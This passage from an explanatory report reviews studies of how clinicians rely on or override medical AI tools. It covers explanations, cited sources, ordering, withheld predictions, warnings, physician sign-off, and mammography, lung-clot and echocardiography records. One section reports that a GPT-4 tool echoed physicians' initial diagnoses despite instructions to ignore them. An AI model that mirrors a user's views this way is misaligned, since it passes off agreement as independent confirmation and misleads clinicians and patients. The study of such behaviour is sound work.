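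A real tool's errors tend to fall on harder cases, but researchers can plant errors in cases that clinicians would easily get right alone. In the lung trial, the pathologists working alone were wrong in at least two thirds of the readings where the AI failed, compared with 17% of readings overall. Planted errors may therefore overstate how often a tool turns a right answer into a wrong one, but they can't show how often the tool and the clinician are both wrong.

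Enriched test sets also make a tool's negative results less reliable than they would be in screening. In the eye-tracking study, the tool missed the cancer in 14 cases and correctly cleared only 6, so 70% of its negative results were wrong. In the imaginary screening program described earlier, fewer than one in a thousand negative results would be wrong. Screening staff therefore have much better reason to trust a negative result than the participants did, and may look even less closely at the few that are wrong.

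Testing without real patients could bias the results in either direction. Participants may take less care because a mistake hurts nobody, or more care because researchers are watching. They usually can't examine the patient, ask another question or call a colleague, any of which might expose an error. In one of the more lifelike studies, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians received spoken suggestions while interviewing a simulated patient, and the researchers again saw signs of over-reliance.

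Most experiments are also too short to show how clinicians' reliance on AI changes over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) found that radiologists in one hospital system rejected 30% of an AI's positive findings at first but only 12% by the second year.

A more realistic experiment would use a tool's own errors at their natural rate, but it would have to be very large. If a tool is wrong 2% of the time, researchers need 5,000 readings to observe 100 wrong outputs, and those might come from only about a dozen distinct cases. Using case sets enriched with wrong outputs is a reasonable shortcut if researchers also record unaided readings and report the harm per wrong output. A hospital can then multiply this harm by the tool's error rate among its own patients, although this assumes that its clinicians behave as the participants did.

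## Experiments that change the protocol

Clinicians miss many of a tool's errors when its output simply appears on the screen, so researchers have tried adding explanations, changing whether the clinician or the tool goes first, hiding doubtful predictions, attaching warnings, and holding advice back until a physician approves it. Any of these changes can make clinicians reject more wrong outputs, but also more right ones.

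### Explanations that persuade

Explanations are supposed to help people notice when a tool's reasoning is bad, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Medicine in August 2026) tested both possibilities. In the study, 623 lay people tried to tell melanoma from harmless moles, and 153 primary care doctors tried to name skin diseases from photographs. Everyone saw an AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model.

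The table shows how many percentage points lay people's accuracy rose or fell with the AI.

| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. It still raised their average accuracy the most, because the AI was right on 10 of every 12 images. Compared with the prediction alone, the explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, it would lower average accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 42% of the time.

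Wrong AI predictions barely changed the doctors' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's interpretation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training. But the task was also so hard that, without AI, the doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, which left little room for wrong advice to lower their accuracy.

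The same doctors made poor use of correct advice. Their accuracy rose to about 33% with the AI, which was right in about 79% of cases. Many listed the AI's diagnosis second or third instead of first. The written explanation helped them least, adding 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. The explanation did bring their confidence more into line with their accuracy, which could help a doctor judge when to ask a colleague.

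### Reasoning that a radiologist can check

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats: a brief answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning toward a single diagnosis.

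| Format | Gain over no AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. For the list, they refer to the top diagnosis. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

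Spitzer and colleagues argue that seeing the model's reasoning helped radiologists find its errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses more often than those who saw the list, but about as often as those who saw only a brief answer. The advantage over the brief answer came more from radiologists' greater readiness to follow correct diagnoses when they could read the reasoning.

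Some of the advantage also came from GPT-4 itself, which got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it answered briefly. The format still had a significant effect after the researchers adjusted for this, but not when they kept only the cases in which the model's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. The step-by-step group had only four wrong diagnoses, so the study is weak evidence about catching errors.

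The list's poor result is more surprising because doctors are trained to think in lists of possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so the reader stops looking for others. Offering more alternatives could therefore make a tool's errors harder to reject.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Neither showed that clinicians were better at rejecting wrong advice when it came with an explanation. In the skin study, the explanations harmed lay people, who had no training to check them against. The doctors in that study worked outside their specialty from a single photograph, while the radiologists had a patient history and an average of 13.6 years of experience.

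The explanations also differed in how easily a reader could check them. In one radiology case, GPT-4 reasoned from the patient's long-standing blindness in one eye, a mass behind that eye and further masses in the liver, all of which a radiologist could compare with the case. In the skin study, one model made the prediction and a language model then justified it. When the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, the justification was that the mole's two halves didn't match. Someone who checked the photograph might well have agreed and still reached the wrong diagnosis.

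Other experiments also suggest that an explanation protects people from wrong advice mainly when its flaws are visible. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which studied language-model users in general, found that explanations increased reliance on wrong answers but that inconsistencies within them reduced it. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), written explanations led clinical experts to rely far too much on an AI, though they could help when combined with marks on the image. Explanations in that study helped most when their quality matched the quality of the advice. Users lose that clue when a model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer.

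### Links to sources

Citations give the clinician something outside the model to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a tool called CORA that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers with links to its sources. They had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then read CORA's answer, rated whether each source supported it, and gave a final answer.

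Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse. But when the physician and CORA disagreed, what happened depended heavily on whether the physician thought at least one source supported CORA's answer.

| | Source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

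Physicians who found support for a wrong answer gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for those who found none. Sources therefore seemed to help physicians reject bad advice when support was plainly missing, but to mislead them when a real document appeared to back a wrong answer.

The comparison wasn't randomized, so the sources may not have caused all of this. A physician who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have read the source more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. The study also had no group that saw the answers without citations. Even so, supportive sources accompanied 93 corrections and only 15 losses, because CORA was usually right.

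### AI first or clinician first

Reading a case before seeing the AI's opinion should make a clinician less likely to be swayed by the tool, but it may also make the clinician slower to accept good advice. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested whether it matters if the AI or the physician goes first. Each of 70 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. In the first-opinion group, the AI analyzed the case before the physician answered. In the second-opinion group, physicians answered using conventional resources such as PubMed, gave the AI their answers along with the case, and then kept or revised them.

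Graders who didn't know the source of each response scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Clinicians scored higher with either order than with conventional resources. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the first-opinion group scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher.

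The AI scored higher than the unaided physicians, so an order that gave it more influence was likely to raise scores. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so the trial can't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong. In the second-opinion group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after physicians saw the AI's analysis and fell in 8%.

The skin study is more informative about wrong advice. Xu and colleagues report that participants were less accurate on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its suggestion first, although the order made no significant difference to final accuracy overall. They conclude that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. One of their measures supports this only weakly. They called participants "deferential" if they never answered correctly when the AI was wrong. Among doctors who saw written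 explanations, showing the AI's suggestion first raised the share of deferential participants by 19 percentage points. But the 153 doctors were split across eight conditions, about 19 in each, so the difference amounts to roughly four people.

The measure can also count doctors as deferential when they simply found the cases difficult. A doctor who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of getting each such case right would get two wrong 78% of the time, and would then count as deferential. That may partly explain why participants classed as deferential had also done worse without AI.

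When the physician answers first, that answer can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI gave the second opinion, but in only 3% when it gave the first. The model seems to have favored what the physician had written, despite instructions to ignore it. A physician might take this agreement as confirmation when the AI was partly repeating the physician's own view. A hospital can avoid the problem by having the model analyze the case without the physician's answer and showing its result after the physician has answered. Image-reading software that receives only the scan already works this way.

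Workflow design may matter as much as order. An earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement in their trial to the design of their customized version, which set the physician's diagnoses beside its own and commented on each. But only 8% of their participants were new to generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial, so experience may also have helped.

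### What happens when the tool stays silent

To keep wrong advice from misleading clinicians, a tool could hide the predictions most likely to be wrong, an approach called selective prediction. Researchers have usually estimated its benefits by assuming that clinicians who get no prediction decide as they would if the tool didn't exist. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians.

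The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. The other group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction. The researchers could hide every wrong prediction because they already knew the diagnoses. No real tool could do this, so they also hid a few right predictions to make the test more realistic.

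These results cover only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong and the few for which the researchers hid a correct prediction.

| | Right treatment decisions | Healthy of the condition but treated | Had the condition but untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed nearly all the extra overtreatment they had caused. But missed treatment stayed about as common as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions. It was 11 percentage points more common than with no AI.

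Whether withholding predictions helps therefore depends on what it is compared with. Among 100 patients who have a condition and 100 who don't, withholding the predictions instead of showing them spares 14 people unnecessary treatment but leaves one more sick person untreated. That is better overall unless a missed treatment is more than 14 times as bad as an unnecessary one. Compared with having no AI, withholding is worse on both counts, because it leaves 11 more sick people untreated and treats one more person unnecessarily. The tool could still be worth having for its correct predictions, which these figures mostly leave out.

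Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction to mean that the AI had found no disease, even though they had to confirm that it didn't mean this before continuing. Or the remaining predictions may have drawn their attention. If the tool rates heart failure as likely and defers on pneumonia, for example, the clinician already has one explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may not look hard for another.

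With ordinary tools, it is also reasonable for clinicians to be reassured when a patient isn't flagged. In the first section's hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 5 of the 860 people the tool cleared were sick, so the absence of a flag lowered a patient's chance of disease from 5% to 0.6%. A clinician used to such tools may be reassured in the same way by one that shows nothing only because it has no advice. The radiographer who expected triage software to flag a child's brain hemorrhage made a similar mistake.

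Experience with decision-support tools may correct the habit. Withholding raised missed treatment by 13 points over no AI among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, and by 2 points among those who had. The comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

These results are relevant to protocols that refer uncertain cases to people. One blank line among several completed ones is easier for a radiologist to overlook than a referral of the whole chest X-ray, which makes it clear that nobody has read the image. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in wildlife conservation in which the AI gave either all its output or none, and withholding the output did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. A medical tool might work better if it named the condition it had not assessed and required the clinician to record a decision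 about it.

### Warnings and forced checks

A tool can instead show doubtful advice with a warning. Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who also ran the earlier Pakistani trial with planted errors, tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They randomized 72 physicians trained in AI to receive a language model's recommendations with or without such a warning. Unlike the coaching that clinics in Nairobi gave their staff, the warning changes only what appears on the screen.

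ClinicalTrials.Veeva describes the design under the trial's registration number, NCT07328815. The format is the same as in the earlier trial, except that every physician sees ChatGPT recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. The nudge has two parts. The top of the panel shows ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. Each recommendation also carries a color based on the average confidence of three language models:

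- red if that average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy;
- orange if it is above that accuracy but below 100%;
- green only if it is 100%.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%, and the three models are 95%, 92% and 80% confident in a recommendation. Their average confidence is 89%, below the usual 90%, so the physician sees a red signal. A green signal requires all three models to be completely confident, so a lot of correct advice could be marked orange or red. Physicians might then reject good recommendations or develop alert fatigue. The main outcome is the quality of the physician's reasoning, so a full assessment of the nudge has to compare its effect on the three flawed cases with its effect on the three sound ones.

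The planted errors may also make the colors look more useful than they would be in a clinic, because other models can probably spot a mistake that a researcher inserted into a good answer more easily than one they would have made themselves. The accuracy figure may reassure physicians instead of warning them, since ChatGPT's score on standard datasets is likely far above the 50% of recommendations that are sound in this trial. The same group gets both parts of the nudge, so the trial can't separate their effects.

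Requiring a reason is a stronger measure than showing a color. Chanda and colleagues' experiment came close to requiring one, because physicians had to judge every source before giving a final answer. Many still gave up right answers when a source seemed to support CORA's wrong one. A form with the question "Does the evidence support this?" may therefore prevent careless acceptance but not sincere mistakes. The experiment had no group that skipped the ratings, so we can't tell how many errors the ratings prevented.

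The evidence on slowing clinicians down is indirect. In the pathology experiment with a 10-second countdown, time pressure made experts give the AI's estimate more weight, which suggests that an enforced pause might have the opposite effect. Spitzer and colleagues found that the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over no AI shrank from 12.2 points to 4.6 when they adjusted for decision time and text length, so some of the benefit may have come from radiologists spending longer on the case. A pause on every output would also delay the correct ones.

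### Approval before advice reaches the patient

The strictest protocol withholds any diagnosis or advice from the patient until a physician signs off on it. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google with a system called g-AMIE, in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. The AI interviews a patient by text chat, where it may not give a diagnosis or advice, then drafts a medical note and a message to the patient. A primary care physician later reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

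Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. The AI handled each scenario, as did a nurse practitioner or physician assistant and an early-career physician, all under the same restrictions. The overseeing physicians had at least five years' experience and didn't know whether a person or the AI had written each draft.

The clinicians sent the AI's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios and rejected it in the other four. In 55% of scenarios they saw no clinically significant reason to change the message. They edited the treatment plan more heavily, and considered those changes clinically significant in half of the scenarios. Common edits included adding an urgent referral and shortening the AI's long notes.

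Independent physicians compared the notes before and after editing, and judged that the edits had improved the AI's diagnoses in 4 scenarios, worsened them in 13 and left their quality unchanged in 43. In the terms of the break-even rule, the reviewers spoiled more diagnoses than they fixed. Some of the apparent damage may reflect differences in taste, since raters could mark down an editor who cut the AI's justification to save space. Vedadi and colleagues also point out that editors and raters may have had different uses for the notes in mind.

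Approval was also only loosely related to accuracy. The overseeing physicians accepted 93.3% of messages from the AI and the same share from nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In an automated comparison with the scenarios' known diagnoses, the leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of the AI's cases and 63.3% of those handled by the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Some approvals of messages with a wrong leading diagnosis may have been sound, because such a message can still give safe advice, for instance by ordering the right test. The researchers planted no errors in the drafts, so the share of errors the physicians would catch is unknown.

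Review took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. They still found it demanding, because they had to work through a long note about a patient they had never met. In interviews, they also said they wanted more ways to contact the patient. A physician who doubted a diagnosis couldn't ask the patient another question, and had to either send the message or order a new consultation. This made rejecting a draft much more work than approving it, even when a short question might have settled the matter.

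## What hospital and screening records show

Hospital and screening records can show how often clinicians override a tool when a real patient depends on the decision, which experiments can't. They are weaker evidence on whether the overrides are right, because of the selective labels problem described in the first section. The most complete records come from imaging, where both the tool's output and the clinician's report stay on file.

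### Lung clots in an American health system

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Doctors check for one with a CT scan, using dye that makes the blood vessels show up white. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied 117,063 of these scans, read by 389 radiologists at eight sites of one US health system between 2012 and 2024. The sites introduced an FDA-cleared AI tool between August 2019 and July 2022, so they could compare the tool's output with the radiologist's diagnosis for only 53,880 scans.

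When the tool detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the reading queue and shows an orange alert with a preview image and a heat map. If it finds no clot, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker. Radiologists agreed with 84% of the flags and 97% of the all-clears when each radiologist was weighted equally. When each scan was weighted equally, they rejected 16.3% of flags and 1.8% of all-clears.

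Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take the gap as a sign that radiologists accept all-clears more readily than flags. But a gap this large could appear even if radiologists trusted both equally, because they diagnosed a clot in only about one scan in ten. If their diagnoses were always right, the tool had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98%, yet at that clot rate it was wrong in 16% of its flags and only 2% of its all-clears. Radiologists made the two kinds of override nearly equally often, rejecting about 940 flags and diagnosing about 850 clots after an all-clear.

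Radiologists who agreed with the tool didn't necessarily rely on it. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after they had opened the scan, and they hovered the pointer over only about a third of the alerts. In many of the cases where the two agreed, the radiologist would probably have found the clot without the tool.

### Why rejections fell

Radiologists' rejection of flags fell from nearly 30% to 12 or 13% by the second year, then roughly leveled off. Their disagreement with all-clears stayed at 2 to 3% throughout.

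Clinicians may have learned from what happened to flagged patients and stopped rejecting correct flags, or they may have become more deferential and stopped checking. The override rate alone doesn't show which happened, as the invented numbers in this table illustrate. Each column covers 100 flags.

| | Learning, first year | Learning, second year | Deference, first year | Deference, second year |
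|---|---|---|---|---|
| True flags rejected | 21 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| False flags rejected | 9 | 9 | 27 | 10 |
| False flags accepted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| All rejections | 30 | 12 | 30 | 12 |
| Wrong final decisions | 22 | 4 | 4 | 20 |

The rejection rate falls from 30% to 12% in both the learning and deference cases. Wrong decisions about flagged scans fall from 22 to 4 with learning but rise from 4 to 20 with deference.

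Another possible explanation, suggested by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, is that hospitals encourage radiologists to agree with the tool to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits. Staff turnover may also have contributed. The average radiologist was active in the data for only 1.7 years after the tool arrived, so some radiologists counted in the second-year rate were not counted in the first-year rate.

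The flags may also have improved, although the researchers report that the tool's core functions stayed the same. The tool flagged about 11% of scans. If radiologists accepted another 18 of every 100 flags and nothing else changed, the share of scans with a clot diagnosis would rise by about 2 percentage points. The researchers saw no such rise, but the share varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, so a rise that small could easily have gone undetected.

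### Differences between radiologists

Radiologists at the 95th percentile for rejections rejected about 65% of flags in the first year, 30% in the second and about 50% in the fifth. The median radiologist rejected none in the fifth year. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that large differences between radiologists persist after years of use.

Much of that spread could be chance. The less busy half of the radiologists read only 1,920 scans between them. At the tool's usual rate, those scans would include about 200 flags, or two to three per radiologist. A radiologist with two flags can only have a rejection rate of 0, 50 or 100%. The busiest 42 radiologists read more than three quarters of the scans, so the spread among them would be better evidence of real differences in judgment.

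Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0%. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the researchers made several such comparisons. Experience and the number of scans read made no significant difference.

The pattern for engagement with the tool is harder to interpret. The researchers split radiologists into four groups by how often they hovered over an alert before signing the report.

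| Share of alerts hovered over | Flags rejected |
|---|---|
| 8% | 19% |
| 18% | 12% |
| 26% | 9% |
| 45% | 19% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group relied on their own reading instead of the tool, while the last group examined the tool's evidence closely and found reasons to reject it. If so, two departments could have the same override rate, one because its radiologists ignore the tool and the other because they check it carefully. But the doubt could also come first, since a radiologist who already doubts a flag has more reason to look at the preview. The software also recorded every hover as exactly one minute long, so the data don't show whether a radiologist glanced at the preview or studied it.

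### Why repeat scans can't settle who was right

A second scan might show whether the radiologist or the tool was right about the first. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan went through the tool, 1,375 (3.8%) had another scan within 30 days.

When the radiologist had rejected the tool's flag, the radiologist and the tool both found no clot on 65% of repeat scans and both found one on 31%. These percentages appear to come from only 26 patients, so the 31% would be eight people. When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot despite the tool's all-clear, both found no clot on 54% of repeat scans, or about 26 of 48 patients.

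The few patients who return are also unusual. A doctor who orders a second scan probably has a reason, such as worsening breathlessness, so rejected flags that turned out to be clots may be overrepresented. Patients whose missed clots caused no further trouble would not appear.

The lungs can also change between scans. Patients diagnosed with a clot usually receive blood thinners, and patients without a clot can develop one. Even when the radiologist and the tool had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one on only 36% of repeat scans. A clear second scan is therefore weak evidence that the first diagnosis was wrong.

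Death rates are weak evidence about the tool's effects. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe them as roughly unchanged after the tool arrived. Deaths within a year stayed at about 12%, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%. That rise can't be attributed to the tool or to how radiologists used it, because the later period included the COVID-19 pandemic and the share of scans from emergency departments grew from 56% to 75%.

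### Overrides in both directions in German breast screening

Two radiologists independently read every mammogram in Germany's national screening program. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. In the PRAIM study, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues studied 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For 260,739 of the women, at least one of the two radiologists used a viewer with AI software from the company Vara.

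The software tags the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the worklist before anyone reads them. Its safety net, described earlier, alerts radiologists when they call one of the most suspicious examinations normal. They then see the suspicious area and either change or keep their assessment.

| | Safety-net alert shown | Tagged normal |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 2,233 | 154,891 |
| Sided with the alert, or sent to consensus despite the tag | 1,077 (48%) | 8,032 (5.2%) |
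| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |
| Recalls per cancer | 2.7 | 95 |

Radiologists rejected 52% of the alerts they saw. The consensus conference then vetoed about half of the alerts radiologists had accepted, so 76% of the alerts shown led to no recall.

The 204 cancers are 12% of those found in the group. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed them, but the second reader might have caught some. In 61 of the 204 cases, the abnormal cells were still confined to the milk ducts. Some cancers of this kind never become dangerous, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment.

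Overriding the normal tag was much less productive. The recalls led to 20 cancer diagnoses and 1,885 false alarms. By the harm rule given earlier, these overrides were worthwhile only if missing one of those cancers is more than 94 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. Many people might accept that many false alarms to find a cancer, but the overrides also required about 400 consensus discussions for each cancer found.

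Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. They estimated that the recall rate would have been 15% lower than in the group without AI and the detection rate 16.7% higher, compared with 17.6% higher in the study itself. This supports the case for autonomous reports on normal screens, for which Vara has since received certification. However, Vara funded the study and helped design and write it, and several of the researchers work for the company.

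### Whether the normal tag made readers less careful

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds on those with no AI output and 99 seconds on those that the safety net covered. The mammograms tagged normal were probably easier to read, and the researchers couldn't time readings done without AI, so the 16-second median isn't good evidence that radiologists barely checked them. The 99 seconds may include a second look after the alert.

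The group without AI is a better comparison, because the software also rated those mammograms in the background. Radiologists in that group sent 5.1% of the mammograms rated normal to consensus, almost the same as the 5.2% in the AI group. But they found 25 cancers among 107,164 of these examinations, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 in the AI group.

Automation bias could produce that difference, since a reader who sees the word "normal" may search less thoroughly. Eisemann and colleagues say the tag may reduce unnecessary recalls through automation bias. The bias could also cause readers to miss cancers.

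The comparison is not a fair test, though, because radiologists could see each examination's tag before choosing a viewer for it. Some opened tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software, partly for its better zoom. If they also tended to switch when a tagged mammogram looked odd, more of the cancers would end up in the group without AI. Chance could also explain much of the difference, since the two groups had only 45 cancers between them.

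### What happened after clinicians dismissed a flag

German radiologists rejected 1,156 safety-net alerts. Eisemann and colleagues could not tell which rejections rightly spared women more tests and which missed a chance to find a cancer early, and left the question to a follow-up after two to three years.

In de Vries, Lip and colleagues' *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), two readers in Aberdeen assessed mammograms from 10,889 women without seeing the AI's opinion. In 1,345 cases, they decided against a recall but the AI recommended it. Two or three readers then reviewed each of these cases with the AI's marks. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer, and dismissed the other 1,290 recommendations, or 96% of the total.

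The reviewers dismissed 54% of those flags because the area had not changed noticeably since an earlier mammogram, and 30% because it looked benign. Another 7% were calcium deposits in blood vessels. The reviewers saw no lesion in only 2.4% of cases, so the tool had usually marked something real that they judged harmless.

The readers settled 63% of the reviews within 30 seconds and recalled fewer than 1% of those women, compared with 5 of the 16 women whose reviews took more than two minutes. The quick reviews weren't necessarily careless, since an obviously benign mark takes little time to dismiss, and three of the 11 cancers were found after reviews of under 30 seconds. Arbiters had already considered four of the 11 cases, before anyone saw the AI's opinion, and decided against a recall. The service still needs three years of follow-up to learn how many of the 1,290 dismissed flags were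 early signs of cancer.

### Flags from a machine and flags from a colleague

The AI's flags in Aberdeen may have been so poor that it was right to dismiss 96% of them. A Swedish trial allows a more direct test of bias, because flags from the AI and from human readers went to the same consensus discussion. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, covers 54,991 women whose mammograms two radiologists and an AI tool each read independently.

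| Who flagged the mammogram | Women flagged | Recalled | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 25% |
| Two radiologists | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 34.2% |

Consensus discussion led to recall three times as often when only one radiologist had flagged a woman as when only the AI had. The two groups were almost the same size, but 19 women flagged by the AI were diagnosed with cancer, compared with nine flagged by a radiologist. When two radiologists flagged a woman and the AI did not, the discussion often led to recall, but the woman usually did not have cancer.

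These results suggest automation neglect but don't prove it. If the AI's flags were easy to sort into likely cancers and harmless marks, the panel may have recalled the right 86 women and correctly dismissed the other 1,800. To find out, researchers would have to count the cancers that later appeared among the dismissed women. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the team planned to do this once enough time had passed.

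### Following dismissed flags for 39 months

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used old mammograms from two London screening centers, covering 45,602 women after exclusions. They already knew which women had developed cancer within 39 months, so they did not have to wait for outcomes. A Google AI tool replaced the second reader, and 22 readers working in pairs arbitrated the cases that each center's rules sent to arbitration. The pairs saw the first reader's opinion and the areas the AI had marked (Xi and Golden, 2026, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*). This was an experiment, so the decisions did not affect any woman's care.

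The pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers. Another 28 were interval cancers, which cause symptoms between screening rounds, and 52 were found at the next round, about three years later.

Some of these decisions were reasonable given what the pairs could see, although Xi and Golden describe them as mistakes. Experts had marked the true location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. For 36 of those 84, the AI was right that the woman had cancer but marked only the wrong place. A reader who checked that place and found nothing had no good reason to recall her. For another 24, the AI marked only the cancer, and these cases are stronger examples of a bad override.

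Arbitration also had large benefits. Based on the published rates, it prevented about 3,900 unnecessary recalls in the AI arm, but it also dismissed 117 cancers that at least one of the two readers, human or AI, had flagged. That is about 33 unnecessary recalls avoided for each cancer dismissed. More tests might not have found all 117, since some were probably too small to detect at the time.

In the London data, earlier mammograms were available for 75% of the 93 women whose cancers the pairs dismissed, compared with 51% of all the cases that went to arbitration in the AI arm. Readers may sometimes be reassured by a lack of change when the cancer is only growing slowly. In Aberdeen, a lack of change was the reason for more than half of the dismissals. Comparison with old images is still worthwhile because it prevents many false alarms, but those Aberdeen dismissals deserve particular attention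 when the follow-up data arrive.

### Stress tests of the heart

Breast screening tests healthy women for a rare disease, whereas stress echocardiography tests patients whose doctors already suspect narrowed heart arteries. A clinician watches ultrasound images of the heart at rest and under stress from exercise or a drug, looking for a part of the heart wall that stops moving normally.

*Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 854 patients from the arm of a British trial in which clinicians received reports from a tool called EchoGo Pro. The tool rates patients as high or low risk but does not analyze poor images.

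| Clinician's interpretation | Tool: high risk | Tool: low risk | Tool: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 77 | 38 |
| Negative | 36 | 474 | 181 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 7 | 3 |

Clinicians reached a negative result for 36 of the 74 patients the tool rated high risk (49%) and a positive result for 77 of the 558 it rated low risk (14%). Mahdavi and colleagues report an overall agreement rate of 60%, but that figure counts the 222 refusals as disagreements. When both the clinician and the tool gave an answer, they agreed 82% of the time.

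Disagreement was more common in patients with other health problems:

- 28% with existing coronary artery disease, and 16% without;
- 26% with diabetes, and 16% without;
- 22% with high blood pressure, and 14% without.

These groups overlap, and each comparison doesn't adjust for the others. Still, the comparisons fit a separate survey about AI tools in general, in which British cardiologists attributed disagreements mainly to AI's failure to consider a patient's history and other illnesses. If the clinicians' extra knowledge was accurate, a veto should help these patients most. But their images may also be harder for both clinicians and the AI to interpret.

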